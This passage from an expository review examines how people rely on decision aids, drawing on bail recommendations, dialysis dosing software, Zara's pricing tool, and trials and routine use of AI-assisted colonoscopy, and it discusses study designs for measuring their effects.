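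Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups: one has the aid throughout, one never has it, one gets it at staggered times, and one loses it at staggered times. In week 10, the researchers can measure the habituation effect by comparing people who have just got the aid with people who have had it all along. They can measure the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it.

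This design needs many participants. With 20 time periods there are 40 different schedules, so a trial needs at least 40 people, one for each. In simulations of the automation bias pattern, the design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment when *b* was 0.2, and about 3,700 when *b* was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. A researcher who wants only the global effect would do better to give the aid to half the participants throughout and never to the rest. Both designs require more than one decision-maker, so a county with one bail judge could not use either.

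Doctors with the aid may also tell colleagues without it what they have learned. Comparing the two groups would then no longer isolate the aid's effect, so researchers may need to randomise whole hospitals.

### Kentucky after the first years

Administrative records can cover a much longer period than most trials. In Kentucky, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points after the 2011 law recommended release without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform, a decline that a study of only the first few months would have missed.

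Judges may have paid attention to the recommendations while they were new and then returned to their old habits, but a falling release rate does not establish this, because the rate might have fallen further without the law. If it would have dropped from 63% to 57% but instead dropped to 61%, the recommendations would still be raising releases by four points, as much as at the start. The law's limit on arrests for minor offences may also have left judges with more serious cases, although that should have lowered the rate soon after the law took effect, not gradually.

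A better test would be to repeat Albright's comparison with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, for each later year if the scoring method stayed the same. Researchers could also follow individual judges. According to Stevenson and Doleac, some Kentucky judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants and others to almost none, with a median of 37%. The statewide rate could therefore fall because lenient judges retired, even if no judge changed their mind about the recommendations.

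### Kidney doctors and the previous dose

Preti, in *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, studied doctors who treated the same dialysis patients month after month for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. After each monthly blood test, software recommended a dose of a drug that raises haemoglobin, and the doctor could accept, reject or ignore the recommendation.

The software's developer supplied about 1.5 million recommendations from 2013 to March 2024. Preti analysed 584,379 of them, from 1,066 doctors in eight countries. Most of the others came from doctor IDs with more than 200 recommendations a month, which several people had probably shared. Doctors accepted 55% of the recommendations analysed.

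Whether doctors accepted the software's advice depended strongly on treatment guidelines and the previous dose. The guidelines set a target haemoglobin level of 10 to 12 grams per decilitre and advise against the drug above that range. Doctors were 23 percentage points more likely to accept advice to withhold the drug from a patient above the range than advice to give it to a patient within the range. They were 37 points less likely to accept advice to withhold it from a patient below the range, though the software rarely gave such advice. They were about 30 points more likely to accept a recommendation that repeated the previous dose than one that changed it.

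Preti concludes that doctors' reliance on the software is based on their norms, habits and routines. The results fit that conclusion, but some doctors would have repeated last month's dose even without the software, and the records contain no unaided decisions from which to estimate how often. The software may also have recommended the previous dose, in which case the habit of repeating it partly reflects earlier reliance.

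Where the guidelines left more room for judgement, doctors were about 40 percentage points less likely to accept a recommendation to increase the dose than one to repeat it. Most of that reluctance disappeared when the patient's haemoglobin was below the target range, so clinical need could outweigh habit.

The evidence on experience is weaker. Preti expected doctors with longer service to accept fewer recommendations, but in the most detailed analysis they accepted slightly more. An extra 3.4 years at the company's clinics raised acceptance by an estimated 6 points, and an extra 32 months since a doctor first used the software raised it by 5. Both estimates could easily be due to chance.

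The effects of length of service and time with the software may be the same effect. Each is about 0.15 points a month, and the analysis compares a doctor's decisions within a single calendar year, when both grow by the same number of months. It therefore can't separate growing skill as a doctor from growing familiarity with the software. The number of recommendations a doctor had already handled made no detectable difference.

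Acceptance tended to fall over the whole period. One possible reason is that the software received no important updates while doctors' ideas about treatment changed. The clinic accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance, compared with 9% for the doctor, so some of these habits may depend more on the workplace than on the individual doctor.

### Old pricing habits at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the managers who set prices in each country during end-of-season sales at the fashion retailer Zara. These managers had usually cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, or if the cut would merge two price categories and leave them with fewer decisions. They kept to this routine after getting a tool that recommended the prices it predicted would earn the most revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold.

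In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61% of the tool's recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46%. When they overrode the tool, they tended to make larger price cuts and keep fewer price categories than it recommended, much as they had under the old routine. For each extra week that the stock seemed likely to last, managers in both groups were about one percentage point more likely to override the tool. Incentives do not easily explain this, because managers' pay rose with the revenue they brought in.

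Workload affected the two groups differently. For each additional price category, managers in countries with Zara's own shops were 2.6 points more likely to override the tool, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely. A heavier workload seems to lead some people to return to a familiar method and others to rely on the tool.

In summer 2011, Zara's tool began to show managers their sales revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect. A year later, Zara added each manager's figure from the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other group. A figure of 60%, for example, means little to a manager unless she knows she had 65% at the same point last year.

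Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but franchise managers had more room to increase their adherence. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also found that the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least increased their adherence by 15 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 5. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because people with an unusually high or low figure in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. But that tendency would not raise the average for all franchises, so the second change probably helped.

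### Worse decisions without the aid

Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence that people lose skills by relying on aids as nascent, although the fear is widespread. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths that could become cancer. The researchers did not assign exposure to AI at random. If doctors in such a study find fewer growths without AI after they have started to use it, loss of skill is only one possible explanation.

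After a clinic adopts AI, a doctor may find growths in a smaller share of the patients she examines without it because the mix of those patients has changed. Suppose 40% of higher-risk patients and 20% of lower-risk patients have growths, and a doctor working without AI finds them in 80% of the patients who have them. If half of her patients are higher-risk, she finds growths in 24% of all her patients. Suppose the clinic then uses AI mainly for higher-risk patients, so that they make up only a quarter of the patients she examines without it. She now finds growths in 20% of the patients she examines without AI, although her skill hasn't changed.

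The doctor may also have less time for each examination if the clinic schedules more patients. Or she may search less carefully because she is used to the software pointing out suspicious areas. She might recover from this drop in effort in a few days without AI, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to regain.

Researchers can separate these explanations to some extent. Randomly choosing which patients to examine without AI would make the aided and unaided patients comparable, and recording the length of each examination would show whether doctors were rushing more. To test skill, researchers could ask doctors who use AI and doctors who never have to assess the same set of recorded examinations every few months, with the same time limit and a payment for accuracy. The payment should reduce differences in effort, though it might not remove them.

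The stepped double wedge design could also help distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for advice. Wang and Baiocchi measure the skilling effect from the first decisions people make after losing the aid, when either could lower accuracy. But these people continue without the aid until the trial ends, so researchers could see how quickly their accuracy recovers.

People can also fail to acquire a skill when they learn with a decision aid. Sundaresan and Guler (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*, argue that adopting a recommendation tool harms an organisation's ability to learn from experience. A possible reason is that a trainee who sees the recommendation first never commits to her own diagnosis, so she does not discover when she would have been wrong. Trials that recruit only experienced doctors would miss this effect, because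 those doctors learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a similar concern about newly hired call workers in Allegheny County.

A hospital could study this by randomly assigning some trainees to record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's recommendation, then testing all the trainees without the tool a year later. The form of the advice may also matter. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri examine how the precision of advice affects the trade-off between good decisions now and the skills people will need when the advice is missing or wrong.

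## When the same aid gives different results in trials and in routine use

Results from trials and routine practice are hard to compare when the aids differ. Colonoscopy allows a closer comparison because researchers have studied the same kind of software, and sometimes the same product, in both settings.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining as she pulls the camera back out. She looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The decision aid analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether to remove it, and a laboratory checks whether what she removed was an adenoma. A doctor's detection rate is the share of her patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

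### Forty-four trials and two American centres

Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials covering 36,201 cases in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the aid and 36.7% without it. The reported patient counts work out to 43.7% for the aided group, so the gain was 7 or 8 percentage points, depending on which figure is used.

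Early studies of routine use in the United States found no such gain. In February 2022, Stanford's largest outpatient colonoscopy unit installed the aid for three months, while five other units in the same health system did not. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, compared the change at the first unit with the change at the other five. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed at all six units at once. The doctors had the usual start-up training, but nobody told them what the researchers expected to find.

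The doctors used the aid in 97% of eligible procedures. Among the 24 doctors whose results the researchers analysed, the detection rate was 41.8% in 619 procedures before the aid arrived and 40.1% in 619 during the trial.

*Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy* (Nehme, Coronel and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors at a large American referral centre switched the aid on in only 52% of procedures. They detected 1.08 adenomas per procedure once the aid was available and 1.04 before, a difference that could be due to chance. In the study's staff survey, 82% of respondents were concerned about false alarms and 59% about distraction. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports that a later synthesis of non-randomised studies also found no improvement in detection.

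### What the Stanford result can rule out

Stanford's result is less negative than it looks, because its confidence interval includes the average gain in the 44 trials. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the procedure, Ladabaum and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.14 in favour of the aid (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). From a starting rate of 41.8%, that interval runs from a loss of about 4.5 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

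That average also combines many products. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a synthesis of 48 randomised trials, gives separate estimates for each. With GI Genius, the device Stanford used, doctors' detection rate was 1.15 times as high as without it (95% credible interval 1.08 to 1.22). At Stanford, this would have raised the rate from 41.8% to about 48%, an increase that could easily have gone undetected in three months of data from one unit.

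The trial average may also be too high. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, reports possible publication bias, which occurs when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results.

### Randomised trials in ordinary clinics

If the setting caused the gap, randomised trials in ordinary clinics should give results closer to Stanford's, and some do. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found almost no difference in five German practices. MDedge's *AI-assisted colonoscopy doesn’t always improve adenoma detection* describes a similar result from AI-SEE, a trial in four American community centres. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports another such result from seven hospitals in Europe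 and Canada.

Results were more mixed in Leggett, Plowman and colleagues' *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study* (2026), where 86% of patients attended community clinics. Doctors with the aid found clearly more adenomas per procedure (0.74, compared with 0.60 without it), but the rise in their detection rate narrowly missed statistical significance.

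| Trial | Patients | Detection rate without the aid | Detection rate with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| German private practices | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| AI-SEE, screening procedures only | 769 in the whole trial | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Leggett and colleagues | 1,407 | 38.9% | 42.9% |

The first three trials were too small to detect a moderate gain. A trial needs about 600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 48%, and about 2,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 44%. None of the three had as many as 500 in each group. Lux and colleagues had planned for a gain of 9 points. Their confidence interval, from −4.5 to 7.7 points, makes a gain that large unlikely but is consistent with one of 4 or 5.

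The products differed too. The German trial tested software its own researchers had developed, AI-SEE tested EndoVigilant, and Leggett and colleagues tested DEEP2. A weak result in a community clinic may therefore reflect the software as much as the clinic. Leggett and colleagues used one product throughout and found a gain only in the community clinics. They made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence that community clinics benefit more, but it does not suggest that they benefit less.

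### Random access in veterans' hospitals

The best evidence on routine use comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care for American military veterans. In late 2022 it bought over 100 GI Genius devices. It could not afford enough for every medical centre, so it chose at random which centres would get them, according to a registry entry reproduced by MedPath.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities that received a computer-aided detection device with 97 that did not, using data on more than 334,000 procedures. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the device seems to have added about 4.9 percentage points.

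Detection was about 1.10 times as high as it would have been without the device. This is lower than the trial estimate for GI Genius (1.15) but within that estimate's range of uncertainty. For this product at least, the gap between trials and routine use is much smaller than the early studies suggested, and there may be no gap.

### Leaving the aid switched off

An aid cannot help in procedures where it is off. If it adds 8 points when it is on and doctors use it in 52% of procedures, the average gain across all procedures will be about 4 points. A study of one centre could easily miss a gain of that size.

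Doctors at Stanford almost always had the aid on, so optional use cannot explain the result there. It probably explains part of the result at the referral centre. When Nehme and colleagues excluded procedures done without the aid and those done to investigate symptoms or provide treatment, doctors found 1.27 adenomas per procedure, compared with 1.17 before the aid was introduced. That increase is about half the gain in the 44 trials, though it could be due to chance.

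Leaving out the unaided procedures can introduce a new bias, because the doctors chose when to use the aid. If a doctor switches it on mainly for older patients, who tend to have more adenomas, her aided procedures will have a higher detection rate even if the boxes never change what she does. If she switches it on mainly when she is tired, the comparison will make the aid look worse than it is.

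### Trying harder in a trial

Doctors in most colonoscopy trials know that researchers are watching, and they can see whether the aid is on. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which doctors withdrew the camera more slowly and found more adenomas when they knew that somebody was timing them.

If doctors took extra care in every procedure, detection would rise in both groups, so the aid's effect would not be exaggerated. The extra care might even make the aid look less useful by leaving fewer adenomas for it to find. The estimate is too high only if doctors try harder with the aid than without it, perhaps because they want the new device to succeed.

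Doctors' withdrawal times show little sign of this. In AI-SEE, withdrawal took an average of 11.7 minutes with the aid and 10.7 without it. But in procedures where doctors found no polyps, the times were 9.1 and 8.8 minutes, so most of the extra minute was probably spent dealing with polyps. Time is an imperfect measure of care, though, since a doctor can inspect the folds of the bowel well or badly in the same nine minutes.

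A better test keeps doctors from knowing whether the aid is real. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a double-blind trial at a hospital in China that compared a real aid with a sham system. The real aid still led to higher detection, according to AusDoc's *AI beats gastroenterologists in adenoma detection*. Greater effort in the aided group therefore cannot explain all of the benefit seen in trials, though a trial at one hospital cannot show how much of the benefit elsewhere came from effort.

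Routine use might instead make doctors less careful. The software can mark only what the camera shows. Suppose a doctor brings 85% of adenomas into view and recognises 80% of those, so she finds 68% overall. If the software raises recognition to 90%, she will find 76.5%. But if she relies on it and moves the camera less carefully, so that only 76% come into view, she will again find about 68%.

The explanation that most worried Ladabaum and colleagues was that the aid might have led doctors to relax their efforts to expose the whole lining. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the Stanford doctors afterwards. Of the 21 who answered a question about this, six agreed that it might have happened and 12 disagreed. In an earlier survey, almost half had said the aid made them focus more on exposing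 the lining. Doctors with the highest detection rates were the most likely to suspect that they or others had relaxed.

These answers are poor evidence of what the doctors did, since 43% believed, before they learned the results, that the aid had improved their overall performance. The survey is more useful for ruling out distrust as an explanation. After using the aid, about 80% of the doctors trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen, and 71% wanted it for all their procedures. The recordings would be better evidence of how much of the lining each doctor had shown, if reviewers scored them without knowing whether the aid was on.

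### Doctors who already find most adenomas

A doctor who misses few adenomas has little to gain from an aid that finds them. If 60% of her patients have an adenoma and her detection rate is 55%, no aid can raise that rate by more than 5 points. Researchers have therefore suggested that the aid failed at centres such as Stanford because the doctors there already missed few adenomas.

Some evidence supports this. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (2025) reports interim results from eight British hospitals that used the GI Genius aid for three months. The average detection rate of less experienced doctors rose from 19.0% to 35.2%. The experts' rate fell from 40.0% to 36.5%, which could be due to chance. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres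 in 31.9% of procedures before they had an aid and in 39.5% while they had it.

At Stanford, however, doctors with low detection rates did not clearly gain more from the aid than those with high ones. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports a larger difference among strong detectors at one clinic (45.8% with the aid and 39.2% without it) than among weak ones (20.0% and 19.3%). Each of the clinic's two groups contained only two doctors.

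The veterans' study is much more informative because it included 816 doctors. Dominitz and colleagues divided them into five groups by their earlier detection rates and found no link between the starting rate and the gain. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that he had expected doctors with low detection rates to benefit more, but even those who had started above 65% improved. Stanford's doctors also had a lower average rate than the veterans' doctors, so high skill is unlikely to be the main reason for Stanford's result.

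The apparent benefit of an aid also depends on the measure. The detection rate counts patients with at least one adenoma, so finding a second in the same patient does not raise it. In Leggett and colleagues' trial, the aid led doctors to find about 14 more adenomas per 100 patients, but only 4 more patients with an adenoma. Reporting only detection rates would have left out much of the difference.

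### Different patients and different years

Detection rates also depend on who comes to the clinic. Older patients and those who have had polyps removed before have more adenomas. Random assignment should even out such differences between groups, but comparing one period with another may not.

Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, compared the six months before and after an Australian hospital introduced an aid. Among four doctors who used the aid in most but not all procedures, the detection rate rose from 29.0% to 41.9%. Nurses estimated from memory how often each doctor used it.

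Nearly all of that gain came from procedures to investigate symptoms or abnormal test results. The published figures imply that detection rose from about 20% to 36% in these procedures, but only from 47% to 50% in screening and follow-up procedures. The hospital's patients were almost four years older on average in the second period. Across all seven doctors, the aid was still associated with higher detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and the reason for the procedure. But the four doctors performed 393 procedures in the first period and only 105 in the second, so their patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

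Doctors' results change over time even without an aid. Among veterans' doctors who started with a detection rate below 40%, 55% of those with the device later reached 40%, as did 20% of those without it. Some of them had probably started low because, by chance, few of their patients in the first period had adenomas. Without a comparison group, the device would have appeared to account for all 55%, when the difference it made was about 35 percentage points.

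The largest before-and-after study compared American patients examined in 2015–2019 with similar patients examined in 2022–2025, with over 1.5 million in each group, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that the later group had nearly half the rate of interval cancer (bowel cancer that appears between examinations).

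This is weak evidence that the aid prevented cancer. The two groups were examined in different years, and many clinics in the later period had no aid, including the 97 veterans' facilities in the comparison group. Cameras and training may have improved in the meantime, and Rao and colleagues note that the American College of Gastroenterology recently raised its recommended detection rate from 25% to 35%. Someone examined in 2016 has also had many more years to develop cancer than someone examined in 2024, so the comparison would be misleading unless the researchers followed both groups for equally long.

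There is much less randomised evidence on cancer. Dominitz and colleagues found no significant difference in how many cancers doctors detected, and they could not tell whether the extra adenomas were large or small. In the 44 trials, the aid made little difference to the number of advanced growths (those most likely to become cancer) found per procedure. Doctors found at least one advanced growth in slightly more patients with the aid than without it, 12.7% compared with 11.5%.

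Finding more small adenomas has a drawback, because patients who have had them may need more frequent examinations. MDedge cites a pooled analysis of nine trials in which the aid raised the share of American patients needing intensive follow-up by 2.9 percentage points. A hospital could therefore get the improvement in detection seen in the trials and still not know whether its patients were better off.

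### Designs that connect the two settings

The studies so far are either trials, which may change how doctors behave, or before-and-after comparisons, in which the aid's effect may be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Several designs partly avoid these problems, and a hospital can use them one after another.

In silent running, the aid processes real cases but nobody at work sees its output, much as in the Dane County cases where the judge got no printout.

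For colonoscopy, a hospital could record the software's boxes without showing them to doctors, then compare them with what the doctors removed. Suppose that in 100 procedures the software marks 20 polyps that the doctors left in place. If doctors keep moving the camera in the same way, showing them the boxes could add at most those 20. If they find only 5 more once the aid is on, they may be dismissing correct boxes or exposing less of the lining. If the software had marked only 5, the gain would be small because the software missed polyps or because the doctors were already finding most of them.

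Silent running can't show how doctors will react to the boxes. It also has its own problem of selective labels, because nobody can learn whether a polyp was an adenoma unless it is removed and examined in a laboratory. The hospital would also have to decide in advance what to do when a recording shows a dangerous growth that the doctor missed.

A staggered introduction gives the aid to different sites at different times, preferably in random order. If one hospital gets it in January and another in April, the second serves as a comparison from January through March. A rise of 3 points at both hospitals during those months would suggest a general trend, and a further rise at the first hospital would suggest that the aid had an effect.

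The British hospitals combined this with taking the aid away. Their average detection rate was 27.6% before they had it, 35.0% while they had it and 25.8% afterwards. Steady improvement in cameras or training could not easily produce a rise followed by a fall, but enthusiasm for a new device could, if it faded at about the time the device was removed. These figures cover the first eight hospitals to finish, out of a planned 29.

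Three months may also be too short to show whether a gain lasts. Lux and colleagues cite an American trial that found a significantly higher detection rate in its first half.

The veterans' hospitals randomised access to the device, and doctors then used it as they liked. The resulting estimate of 4.9 points includes every procedure where a doctor left the device off, so it measures the effect of making the device available, which a hospital needs to know before buying one. The Veterans Health Administration used the results and a survey of users to decide to buy devices for all its facilities.

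Researchers can also use randomised access to estimate the effect of switching the device on. If doctors used it in 80% of procedures, an overall gain of 4.9 points would imply a gain of about 6.1 points in those procedures (4.9 ÷ 0.8). The 80% is only an illustration, because the study had no record of use in each procedure. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered the survey said they used the device in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up procedures. The calculation also assumes that the device makes no difference when it is off, which would be false if its arrival had made doctors more careful in every procedure.

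None of these designs shows which individual decisions the aid changed. To find out, researchers can ask people to record a first judgement before they see the output, as Chanda and colleagues did when they showed physicians a language model's answers. The same method could work in a clinic. A doctor would enter her diagnosis, the system would show the model's answer in a random half of cases, and she would then confirm or change her diagnosis in every case. The cases without the model's answer would show how a second look alone affects her diagnoses.

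Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's answer may change the behaviour that the researchers want to measure. A doctor who has written down her diagnosis may defend it more firmly than one who reads the model's answer first, so the results would apply best to clinics that keep this step after the study ends. During a colonoscopy, a doctor can't pause over each stretch of bowel to record a judgement before the software draws a box on the screen. Some trials instead examine each patient twice in a row, which shows how many adenomas the first examination missed, but few clinics could do that routinely.
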